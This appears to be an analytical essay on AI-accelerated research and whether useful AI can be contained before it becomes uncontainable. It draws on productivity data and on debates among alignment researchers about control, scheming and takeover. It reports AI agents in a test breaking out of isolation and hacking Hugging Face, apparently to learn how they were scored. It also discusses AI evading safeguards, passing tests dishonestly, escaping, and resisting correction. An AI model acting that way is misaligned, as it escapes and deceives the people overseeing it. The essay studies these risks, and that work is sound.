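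On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model probably did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the documentation assessed a single model and Anthropic was telling investors where its research is going.

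Counting expected acceleration makes sense because benchmark scores show a speedup only after the research that produced the better models is over, and a company that waited for them would act too late. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't check its forecast. Its announcement is therefore weak evidence about how useful the AI of November 2026 already was.

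### Why more code is not the same as more research

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't make their AI an 8x AI on Greenblatt's scale, which measures how much faster the staff would have to work without the AI to be as useful. Writing code is only part of their job, and code written by AI may be longer or worse. If half of the code merged in 2026 were padding, the increase in useful code would be fourfold.

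Kwa nevertheless thinks the figure implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He tried several standard economic models and all of them gave that result, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree.

The comments on Kwa's note show why this is hard to settle. In Kwa's extreme case, code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work, so researchers who had spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase would mean they were writing a lot of code they didn't need. If researchers wouldn't do that, then the proportion isn't fixed, and the extra code must be of some use.

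The benefit of faster testing depends on where useful ideas come from. One commenter suggested that a team might test product ideas much faster but find good ones about as often as before. For example, a team that used to test five ideas a month might now test forty. If it still thought of only one promising idea a month, most of the extra tests would be on ideas it once would have rejected without writing any code.

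Employees' own estimates are higher still. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and a company speeds up less than its individual employees feel they do. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it had similar doubts about a staff survey because of the small sample, Anthropic's framing and the difficulty of judging such things accurately.

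In METR's own survey, also published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. When asked the same question about different years, participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

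A controlled trial would be better evidence than a survey, but trials have become difficult to run. METR found that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people whom AI probably helps most, so its results probably understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. METR also could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when developers ran several AI agents at once.

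The main figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12x | Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | Informal polls of Anthropic staff |
| 8x | Code merged per day | Anthropic's own count |
| 3x | Speed of work with AI | Self-reports in METR's survey |
| 1.4–2x | Value of work with AI | Self-reports in METR's survey |
| 1.9x | Pace of improvement on benchmarks | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data |

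### How much AI can do by itself

Companies have also begun to publish how much research AI does without close human help. By Anthropic's index, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Rodriguez describes this as work that Claude does from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so their errors would affect these figures.

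Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That is a lot to infer from a few months of data. AI probably took over the easiest quarter of the work first, so the rest may go more slowly.

In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

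Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. On real tasks inside Google, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that took only about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. This is partly because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time. Adjusting for this still leaves the estimates three or four times too high.

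Naam also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. This seriously challenges the prediction that AI will work unsupervised for weeks by next year. It challenges METR's finding less, because an assistant that often fails can still save a lot of time.

Suppose a researcher gives an AI ten tasks that would each take her an hour, and needs ten minutes to check each result. If the AI gets five right, she spends 100 minutes checking and five hours doing the others herself. She finishes in less than seven hours instead of ten. If the AI gets eight right, she finishes in less than four.

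### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much

The best evidence that AI can already do useful safety research comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, including deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards). The systems proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve results on several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

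Their best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods also worked on a benchmark the systems had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. This makes it less likely that the systems had only found a trick for scoring well on particular tests.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the AI's best ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since each had only one attempt, while the AI's result is for the best of its methods. With several weeks and a chance to learn from failed attempts, they might have done considerably better. But starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the AI systems' results, so the systems may not have needed expert guidance on this kind of problem.

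Researchers already knew how to measure progress on all ten problems. An AI could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again, just as it would when improving a model's capabilities. Much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even an AI that isn't scheming could produce a convincing case for a model's safety that contained serious errors nobody noticed. The study of the ten problems doesn't show whether AI could avoid such errors.

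The researcher with ten tasks would lose time by using AI if each result took her 50 minutes to check, even if the AI got eight tasks right. Checking would take more than eight hours and doing the remaining two tasks another two, while she could have done all ten herself in ten hours. AI might have to become far more reliable before it saved any time on safety work that is this hard to check.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that safety research may speed up less than capability research because it is harder to measure. They noted in March that there was little data on whether AI raises productivity as much for safety teams as for other teams.

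They propose 14 ways to track the automation of AI research, several of which would help to answer this question. The cheapest is for a company to ask staff in different teams how much AI helps with each kind of work, and compare the safety teams' answers with the other teams'. These answers would be no more accurate than the polls at Anthropic, but if both groups exaggerated to the same degree, the difference between them would still be informative. A company could also give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Half the tasks would need to come from safety research, whereas most existing benchmarks test software engineering.

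Chan and colleagues also recommend recording how researchers divide their time and how many AI-written results turn out to contain errors. If AI tripled a safety team's output but the team stopped reading most of it, counting experiments would show a large improvement, even though the number of missed errors might show that the team was learning less than before.

### What this implies for 3x and 10x AI

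Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour. She estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, but uses 2 to 3 to be cautious. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times.

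She then adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labour to keep up its new pace. After several months at that pace, she thinks the multiplier might have to be around 10, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, 12x, but METR gives those reports little credence, so the agreement adds little support.

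The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. The table below starts from four estimates of Anthropic's pace. It attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, as METR does, and 60 per cent of progress to software, the lower of the two figures Greenblatt suggested in April. In one column, a quarter of the extra labour is wasted for lack of computing power, as in Greenblatt's estimate for a 3x AI. The other uses Cotra's square, without her allowance for harder ideas.

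| Estimated pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Labour multiplier, a quarter wasted | Labour multiplier, square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 13 |

At METR's central figure of 1.9, Anthropic's best AI is roughly a 3x AI. If Ord is right about 1.4, it falls short of 3x. It is a 10x AI only if the true pace is near the top of METR's range or if Cotra is right about how quickly ideas become harder to find. The multipliers should probably be a little higher than the table shows, because Greenblatt compares AI with what was available in January 2023, while METR compares it with a period when AI was already helping somewhat. They should be lower if the index overstates progress on ordinary work.

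Naam's data also makes 10x seem doubtful. It shows systems reaching 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of a few minutes, while Greenblatt expected a 10x AI to handle tasks about two days long. His two-day figure was a guess, though, and isn't part of the definition.

All of these figures concern capability research. For safety research, there is good evidence that AI can do valuable work on problems with clear measurements, but hardly any evidence about how much it helps with other problems. If AI doubled a safety team's speed, the team might finish three years' worth of remaining work in two years, but not 30 years' worth.

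The AI of late 2026 is therefore probably close to being transformatively useful, and may already qualify on an undemanding reading of "substantially". It is far from the thirtyfold research speed-up that Greenblatt and Shlegeris had in mind. But a company with a 3x AI has reached roughly the point where the ai2040 roadmap predicts scheming will become a serious concern.

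## Whether useful AI arrives before AI that humans cannot contain

The argument that the gap is usable starts from the premise that AI will be able to help greatly with safety before it becomes too capable to contain. Greenblatt and Shlegeris defended this premise in Redwood Research's 2024 case for containment. Their critics reply that any AI good enough at safety research to matter would also be able to escape or overpower the people running it. AI is now close to being transformatively useful, so there is some evidence on the question as well as arguments.

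### Dangerous but containable

Greenblatt and Shlegeris call an AI very dangerous if it could cause an existential catastrophe when nobody takes precautions. They call it uncontainable if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of those safeguards, that containing it isn't feasible. They expect AI companies to build AI that is both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build uncontainable AI.

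They don't expect a period in which AI is useful and harmless. They think the work on Karnofsky's list is about as difficult as surviving and spreading as an independent agent while quickly gaining power. For example, an AI that can run a long research project can keep a complicated plan going for months and adjust it when something fails. Building up money and influence in secret would require the same ability.

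Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect that a careful company could contain its AI up to some level of capability, using resources it could spare, while still getting a lot of useful work from the AI. In 2024 they guessed that containment might take 10 per cent of a company's resources by the time AI help was making the company run twice as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic is running at roughly that speed now. A company unwilling to commit the resources would lose the ability to contain its AI at a lower level of capability than a company that committed them.

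They admit that this part of their case is hard to justify briefly. For every safeguard they have thought of, there are some conditions under which an AI could defeat it, and their optimism comes from working through a great many cases. They also warn that tests of containment could be badly wrong. They think that if the tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1 per cent, the real chance is probably more like 5 to 20 per cent. A company might therefore build an uncontainable AI while its tests still indicated a low risk.

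### Why useful AI need not be wildly superhuman

Containment would probably fail against an AI that was wildly superhuman at something dangerous. Greenblatt and Shlegeris count an AI as wildly superhuman only if a team of people with good tools and months to work could not understand how its output works, or could not have produced the same thing themselves. Output that looks innocent but has an unexpected effect would be especially hard to deal with, because nobody would know to investigate it.

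In most fields, an AI that dominates top experts would do no harm. A Go program that plays moves no professional understands doesn't endanger anyone. Greenblatt and Shlegeris name three fields in which such dominance would be a serious problem: hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific results or conceptual arguments. An AI that does safety research would have constant opportunities to manipulate results.

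They argue that the first transformatively useful AI won't be wildly superhuman at everything, because a weaker AI would already have been transformatively useful. AI about as capable as top human scientists would probably be enough, since a company can run huge numbers of copies quickly and cheaply. Such an AI would fall short of wildly superhuman, but it may not be far below TEDAI, since an AI that matches top scientists is already near that level in research.

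An AI might still be wildly superhuman in a single dangerous field, perhaps because a company deliberately trained it to be. Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagine a company giving a general-purpose AI extra training in protein engineering until it can name a protein with almost any property the company asks for. Its proteins work well in early tests, but nobody can tell whether widespread use would have some terrible effect. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think containment can't solve this unless the AI works in a way people can follow. The company could avoid the problem by giving an ordinary AI a separate protein program to use as a tool. Nothing on Karnofsky's list seems to require the riskier training.

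It could also happen by accident. Suppose the only large collection of text a company could train on was chat logs of people trying to extort and manipulate one another. An AI trained on these logs might be a superb extortionist by the time it was adequate at anything else.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris think such an accident is unlikely in practice. Ability in the dangerous fields should track general ability, as long as companies don't train AI on hacking or persuasion much more than on the work they want done. There are also few dangerous fields, so an AI has few chances to be unexpectedly good at one.

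A simple model shows why the number of fields matters. Suppose an AI's ability in each dangerous field is usually level with its research ability, but varies around it along a bell curve, independently of the other fields. The safety margin is how far ahead of its research ability a dangerous skill would have to be to make the AI uncontainable, measured in standard deviations. The chance that an AI is already uncontainable when it becomes useful is then:

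| Safety margin | One dangerous field | Three fields | Thirty fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 7% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |

When the dangerous skills track general ability more closely, they vary less, and the margin measured this way is larger. The real margin is unknown, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris had little evidence for estimating it in 2024.

They reply to two objections about how AI learns. The first is that AI trains on an enormous record of human conversation, so it might master persuasion before it becomes a good scientist. They answer that evolution has probably done more to make people resist persuasion than to make them good at modern science, so people are harder to beat at persuasion than at science. The second objection is that an AI might know of countless security flaws just from training on the world's code. They aren't convinced that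 a model that programs about as well as a person would automatically notice such flaws during training.

Their main evidence was that language models' strengths and weaknesses were not wildly different from people's on broad tasks such as programming, writing essays and doing research. They acknowledged that this rested on few data points, and the possibility of an unexpected dangerous skill was one of their main uncertainties. They gave perhaps a 30 to 40 per cent chance that much of the ability of early transformatively useful AI would come from imitating how people think, which would tend to keep its strengths and weaknesses similar to people's.

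They were also unsure whether useful AI would need to reason at length in a form that people can't read. They thought containment could work if the AI did the equivalent of three months of human thought this way, but not if it did a thousand years.

### The argument that no AI is both useful enough and weak enough

Joe Rogero argued in October 2025 that no AI is both smart enough to solve alignment and too weak to rebel. He was responding to Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs that beat top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research done on computers. Rogero thinks AIs with these abilities could take over the world if they were also as fast and numerous as today's language models.

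He also thinks such an AI would realise that its aims differed from its developers'. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and trade-offs, and an AI that stopped to ask about each one would never finish anything, so it has to get good at reconciling competing aims, including its own. An AI that worked on alignment would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs.

Rogero allows that a suitable level of capability might exist in principle, but he expects the range to be too narrow for current tools to hit and the leading companies to go straight past it. In a later post he gave a roughly 70 per cent chance that any amount of thinking power sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to outwit and defeat humanity. He thinks it makes little difference whether this power comes from 100,000 AIs working for 20 years or 10,000 working for 500. If he is right,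 dividing the work among many modest AIs would not make it safe.

Mowshowitz had raised a similar problem in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, his response to OpenAI's plan to use roughly human-level AI for alignment research. He argued that an AI below the right level would not be useful, and one above it might be impossible to align, perhaps without anybody realising. He also doubted that "human-level" AI could exist, because AI's mix of abilities is so different from people's.

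Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Chapter 11, they argue that people cannot simply direct AI to solve alignment, because human-level AI could not solve it and, if honest, would admit this. "You'd need an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", they write, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment.

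On this view, AI becomes useful for alignment only above the level of the best human experts, when it is already too dangerous to use. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect the reverse order. The view also reflects pessimism about solving alignment by any means. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts that a Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder declared in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem.

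### How much help is enough

Greenblatt agrees that an AI trusted with all safety work could take over if it were misaligned, and suggests that this is true almost by definition. He also doesn't count on misaligned AIs overlooking their own aims. But he claims that weaker AI can do a lot of useful work while people keep it contained, even though it could not do all the safety work. People would use this labour to make a trustworthy AI, which would eventually take on the safety work.

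Greenblatt and Rogero also mean different things by solving alignment. Rogero means having a superintelligence that would steer the world much as people would want after careful reflection. Greenblatt means having AI slightly more capable than top experts that reliably pursues its developers' aims while it is in charge of safety work. Rogero's 70 per cent estimate is for the harder task, so someone could accept it and still think contained AI could do much of the easier one. Rogero would disagree, because he doubts that AI can make any meaningful progress on alignment until it is catastrophically dangerous.

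But humans might still be able to contain a catastrophically dangerous AI. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also expect useful AI to be very dangerous, which is why they rely on containment. Rogero deliberately left containment out of his post. When a commenter suggested that people could get useful work out of misaligned AIs, Rogero replied that he suspected an AI able to solve alignment could also escape, but that he wanted to study the subject more before going into detail. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that useful AI will be safe by default, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could contain it.

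How much useful AI would help also depends on the kind of safety work that remains. A commenter on Rogero's post compared alignment to an excavation site where nobody knows what lies underground. If it is all sand, enough workers with shovels can clear it, and many moderately capable AIs would be a great help. If there is bedrock under the sand, progress will stop until somebody has a brilliant idea. The commenter thought there was probably bedrock. The automated work on ten well-understood kinds of misbehaviour shows that AI can now make progress on problems that only need more labour, but it provides no evidence about problems that need a brilliant idea.

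A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggested a more modest requirement, an AI that people can trust with year-long machine-learning projects. Thousands of such AIs could produce a slightly more capable successor, so none would have to align something vastly smarter than itself. Another commenter objected that a year of worthwhile research is full of problems nobody planned for. An AI that could deal with them would probably be a general reasoner, able to ask why it was doing the research. A good AI researcher is therefore unlikely to remain unaware of its situation, though it might still be unable to act on what it worked out.

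### Whether a weak AI could protect the world

Yudkowsky made an older and broader version of the objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that a company that builds a safe AI does not make the world safe, because others will soon build a dangerous one. He expected that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. The leading company would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AI.

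His usual example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone couldn't do anything so drastic.

Yudkowsky reasons that if people could already stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, they would not need to wait for an AI to do it. An AI that succeeds therefore has to do something its developers could not work out themselves, against opponents about as capable as those developers. He also thinks no developer can give an AI only the harmless half of a skill. He compares this to driving, where any algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

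Greenblatt and Shlegeris agree that useful AI won't be safe just because it is weak. Yudkowsky likens a powerful AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain it, and containment is also a form of active maintenance. The disagreement is about whether people can maintain containment long enough to get the help they need from the AI.

His argument also leaves out work that people know how to do but don't have time for. Suppose a security team could find and repair every serious flaw in a country's hospital software, but would need 40 years. A contained AI that did the job in one year would achieve something the team could not, without using any ideas that were beyond them. Many such improvements could add up, as Carlsmith argued when he objected to the search for a pivotal act. But they would also have to protect people from other companies' AI, or the careful company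 would only have made its own models safe.

Yudkowsky believes people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects the first failure with a sufficiently dangerous AI to kill everyone. AI labour might provide a century's worth of research, but that alone would not satisfy him, because it would not let people try again after such a failure.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. If he is right, a contained AI could help a great deal by running many more of these earlier experiments.

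How much people learn from earlier AIs depends on how closely those AIs resemble the first one that humans cannot contain. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of Yudkowsky's list, suggested that danger might stay near zero for years and then rise steeply, even if capability grew steadily. Several models in a row might behave well because they could not get away with behaving badly. The next might be only slightly more capable but able to pass its tests dishonestly and escape.

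### AI that can build uncontainable AI

Rogero quotes a colleague who adds the condition that the AI must be able to solve alignment but unable to defeat humanity or design a successor that could. Hardly any AI that greatly sped up AI research would meet this condition for long, because its work would lead towards such a successor.

Shlegeris argues that people should distinguish AI they can't contain from AI that can build such a system, because the two call for different responses. Containing an AI probably becomes hopeless above some level of capability. An AI below that level might know how to build one above it, but its developers could still use it if they prevented it from building a successor without their approval.

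For example, an AI might design a training method that would produce an uncontainable model, but need half the company's computers for three months to run it. While the company controls the computers, the design does no harm by itself. It becomes dangerous if the AI can take over the computers, or if the company decides to use the design. The company could therefore end the useful period by its own decision, even if the AI never escapes.

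Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* also uses the term "sweet spot" for a range of capability in which AI could greatly strengthen safety work but could not disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. People can raise the upper limit of this range by taking better precautions. Suppose, on some scale of capability, AI becomes useful at 60 and uncontainable at 70. Precautions that raised the upper limit to 80 would double the range. Weak precautions could lower the limit to 55, which would eliminate the range.

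The answer to Rogero's question of whether a sweet spot exists may therefore differ between companies. Shlegeris similarly says that if people's defences are poor, an AI can overwhelm humanity without being qualitatively smarter than everyone.

### Whether hacking has run ahead of research

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected the dangerous skills to track general ability as long as companies did not train AI on them disproportionately. Whether skills spread from one field to another is still disputed. Yudkowsky argued that they do, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that this comparison turned out to be wrong in the way that matters. Companies spend billions of dollars on training tasks for particular fields, and their AI improves much faster in those fields than in others.

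One commenter replied that extra training can push a single skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that large gains come from improving everything at once, so AI that becomes a better programmer also becomes a better lawyer. The commenter added that companies train AI hardest on software and AI research, which safety planners would least like it to be good at, while it remains poor at conceptual research. Another commenter disagreed and thought the best published results in automated safety research were stronger than those in capability research, partly because the experiments need less computing power. The first commenter did not think those results were typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

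The premise is open to doubt whichever of them is right. If skills transfer easily, an AI that is good at research will also be good at hacking. If they don't, its hacking can improve faster than its research, because hacking is close to programming and a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. In the bell-curve model, training that raised hacking by one standard deviation relative to research would cut a safety margin of two standard deviations to one, and raise the chance that hacking alone had made the AI uncontainable from 2 to 16 per cent.

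OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in hacking ability in February 2026. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to *Path to Astra*. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This fits the prediction that AI would be very dangerous by the time it was very useful. But the rating does not mean that humans cannot contain Astra. Teams of skilled people also find such flaws, so a model could reach this level without being wildly superhuman in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's sense.

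In a more troubling incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

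This was a serious failure of containment, but it does not prove that the agents were uncontainable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris made their prediction about a company that makes containment a central priority, and better safeguards might have stopped the attack. Investigators were also able to work out afterwards what the agents had done and why, which would have been much harder with a wildly superhuman AI. Still, the premise has little practical use if it holds only for a company more careful than the ones building the most capable AI.

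Greenblatt and Shlegeris had counted catching an AI in the act as a success because they thought it would greatly increase the chance of a shutdown lasting until there were credible solutions. OpenAI's response was milder. According to *Path to Astra*, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. The agents' apparent motive may have made the incident less alarming than an attempt to seize power would have been.

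AI's hacking ability has probably advanced further than some of its research abilities, but not others. AI is also extremely strong at programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. It is weaker at choosing research questions and judging ambiguous evidence, and OpenAI's AI research intern still needs frequent human intervention. The size of hacking's lead is unclear because there is no common scale for comparing hacking with research.

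The more important distinction may therefore be whether work is easy to check. If so, the premise that useful AI arrives first is most plausible for safety work such as finding security flaws, where AI already helps and people can verify its work. The premise is much less plausible for conceptual alignment research, because hacking ability could make an AI uncontainable before it was any good at such research.

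## Whether AI help can make expert-level AI trustworthy

The argument's second premise is that people can use contained AI to help make the first deferable AI trustworthy before handing safety work over to it. The deferable AI has to pursue the aims its developers intended, even on work that nobody can check. It doesn't have to be a superintelligence, since an AI in the basin of good deference could take charge of aligning its successors. The premise is false if no realistic amount of AI labour would be enough, or if people couldn't tell which results to believe.

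### Why this may be easier than aligning a superintelligence

The plan to have AI solve alignment can look circular. As Rogero points out in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb* (2025), people who knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need that AI to solve alignment for them. Greenblatt replied in the comments that arguments for the difficulty of alignment are sometimes about wildly superhuman AI. He agrees that such an AI would be hard for people to align directly, but he thinks it might be much easier to align one just capable enough to take over safety work, partly because he expects weaker AI to be less likely to scheme.

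Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He defines an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) as AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, a term he bases on work by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP. He used to think about how hard it would be for people alone to align a superintelligence, but now considers that the wrong question.

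This argument shows only that the MVP is no harder to build. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but accepts that others may disagree. His MVP is also a smaller step than handing over to a deferable AI, because people could keep supervising it.

Greenblatt doesn't claim that his own target is easy. An AI in charge of safety research will learn a lot about what motivates AIs, including itself, and it must not turn against its developers as a result. He calls this property "mundane reflective stability". For example, an AI reviewing a company's monitoring software might find a gap that would let it avoid correction, and also notice that its training has left it with a slight dislike of being interrupted. A stable AI would report both and carry on with its work.

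Greenblatt thinks this kind of alignment is probably hard to achieve. He also thinks it reasonably likely that AI at this level won't scheme, even without a major advance in steering it. His main claim is that extra effort could substantially raise the chance of success, though he doesn't say a company that made the effort would be safe.

### The objection that alignment is all-or-nothing

Rogero doubts that partial progress on alignment would help. In his view, an AI is misaligned unless its main aim is to work out what people value and act on it. An AI with any other main aim could get more of what it wants by seizing power, and will try once it is clever enough to notice this and strong enough to succeed. Making it 15 per cent aligned instead of 10 per cent would matter only after it had seized power, when it decided what to do with the world. He compares training scheming away to fitting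 ever stronger lids on a drum while the pressure inside keeps rising.

Even if an AI is either an opponent or not, with no partly aligned cases in between, research can lower the odds of getting an opponent. Suppose one training method produces an opponent 40 per cent of the time and a better method does so 10 per cent of the time. A company that uses the better method is much less likely to lose control. Partial progress would be worthless only if almost every AI people could train were an opponent, whichever method they used.

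Rogero believes something close to this because he thinks any difference in basic aims gives an AI a reason to take over. But the strength of that reason could vary a lot. An AI that wanted only to finish its assigned research honestly, and didn't care what happened afterwards, might gain little from power.

Such an AI might not be able to do the job. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that AIs powerful enough to endanger the world will behave as if they care about outcomes, and an AI in charge of safety strategy would have to plan for outcomes years away. It might still care more about staying within its instructions than about any of those outcomes. Rogero concedes that a narrow AI that accepts correction might be safe enough without sharing human values, but he thinks current methods are far from producing one.

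### What each side means by alignment

Rogero and Greenblatt disagree partly because they mean different things by alignment. For Rogero, an AI is aligned if a superintelligence acting on the AI's values would steer the world much as people would want after careful reflection. Greenblatt requires that the AI "robustly pursue the intended aims in practice" while it is in charge of safety work. This means it must not scheme, must really try to do good work even on open-ended tasks, and must be willing to accept some correction.

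An AI could do honest safety research for two years, accept every correction and leave a more trustworthy successor in charge, even though it would fill the galaxy with something most people would find pointless if it had unlimited power. This AI is aligned by Greenblatt's definition but misaligned by Rogero's. Rogero guesses that people will have done about 0.1 per cent of the work of aligning a superintelligence by the time AI can take over safety work. Greenblatt could accept that figure and still think the AI good enough for its job.

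Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, defends a definition close to Greenblatt's in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He thinks alignment should mean "robust reasonable compliance" with a detailed specification, not love of humanity. The AI follows the specification exactly where it is clear, and otherwise does what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. Barak mentions the logician Kurt Gödel, who claimed to have found a contradiction in the American constitution that would permit a dictatorship. He thinks an AI should be clever enough to spot such a reading but too reasonable to act on it. Barak admitted in January 2025 that nobody yet knew how to make AI comply this reliably.

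Even with the two definitions separated, it is unclear whether an AI that lacks human values can be relied on when it has the chance to seize power. Rogero argues that nobody can engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong. He suspects that learning to do so for a weak AI would require understanding its thinking so deeply that most of the work would carry over to superintelligence, so the weak AI would hardly be an easier target. Greenblatt sees no reason why it should be extremely difficult to prevent scheming with ordinary methods in AI that is about as capable as top experts.

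Developers can partly test this on models too weak to take over, by letting them study their own motives and watching how their behaviour changes. If models regularly began to scheme after such reflection, that would be strong evidence against the premise. If they didn't, Rogero could still reply that they had nothing to gain from scheming yet. Neither Greenblatt nor Rogero offers evidence of this kind in their exchange.

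A roughly aligned AI might not repair its own faults. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggested that the first model might treat its misalignment as a set of bad habits that it wanted to break. Another replied that it would correct only what it considered mistakes, so if developers accidentally aimed it at something slightly different from human flourishing, it would get better at pursuing the wrong goal and resist attempts to change it. Greenblatt's requirement that the AI accept correction is meant to prevent this, but people would have to notice the error before they could correct it.

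### Sand and bedrock

More labour helps only with problems that more work can solve. The comment comparing alignment to digging through sand that may have bedrock underneath was by Simon Lermen, who had already made the comparison in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* (Lermen, 2025). He counts small advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as sand. The bedrock might include guaranteeing that an AI accepts correction and answering deeper questions about how agents make decisions.

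Lermen also doubts that interpretability would be enough even if it succeeded. People could see that an AI was plotting to take over and still not know how to build one that wasn't. He adds that it may be impossible in principle for one language model to completely understand another of similar ability, just as no person perfectly understands another person's thoughts.

Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require new ideas that nobody can test right away. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP, an AI that can be trusted to do alignment research, without major advances of this kind, mostly by doing much more of the experimental research they already do. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics research, which wouldn't necessarily require its developers to do much physics.

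*How hard a problem is alignment* gives a more optimistic estimate, measured in person-years of effort. It concludes that AI safety is harder than the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and offers a guess that people have done 10 to 20 per cent of the work. If so, the remaining work is four to nine times what people have already done, and a large amount of AI labour could plausibly supply it. However, counting person-years treats all the work as interchangeable, which Lermen disputes. The essay also expresses discomfort with leaving AGI to align itself unsupervised.

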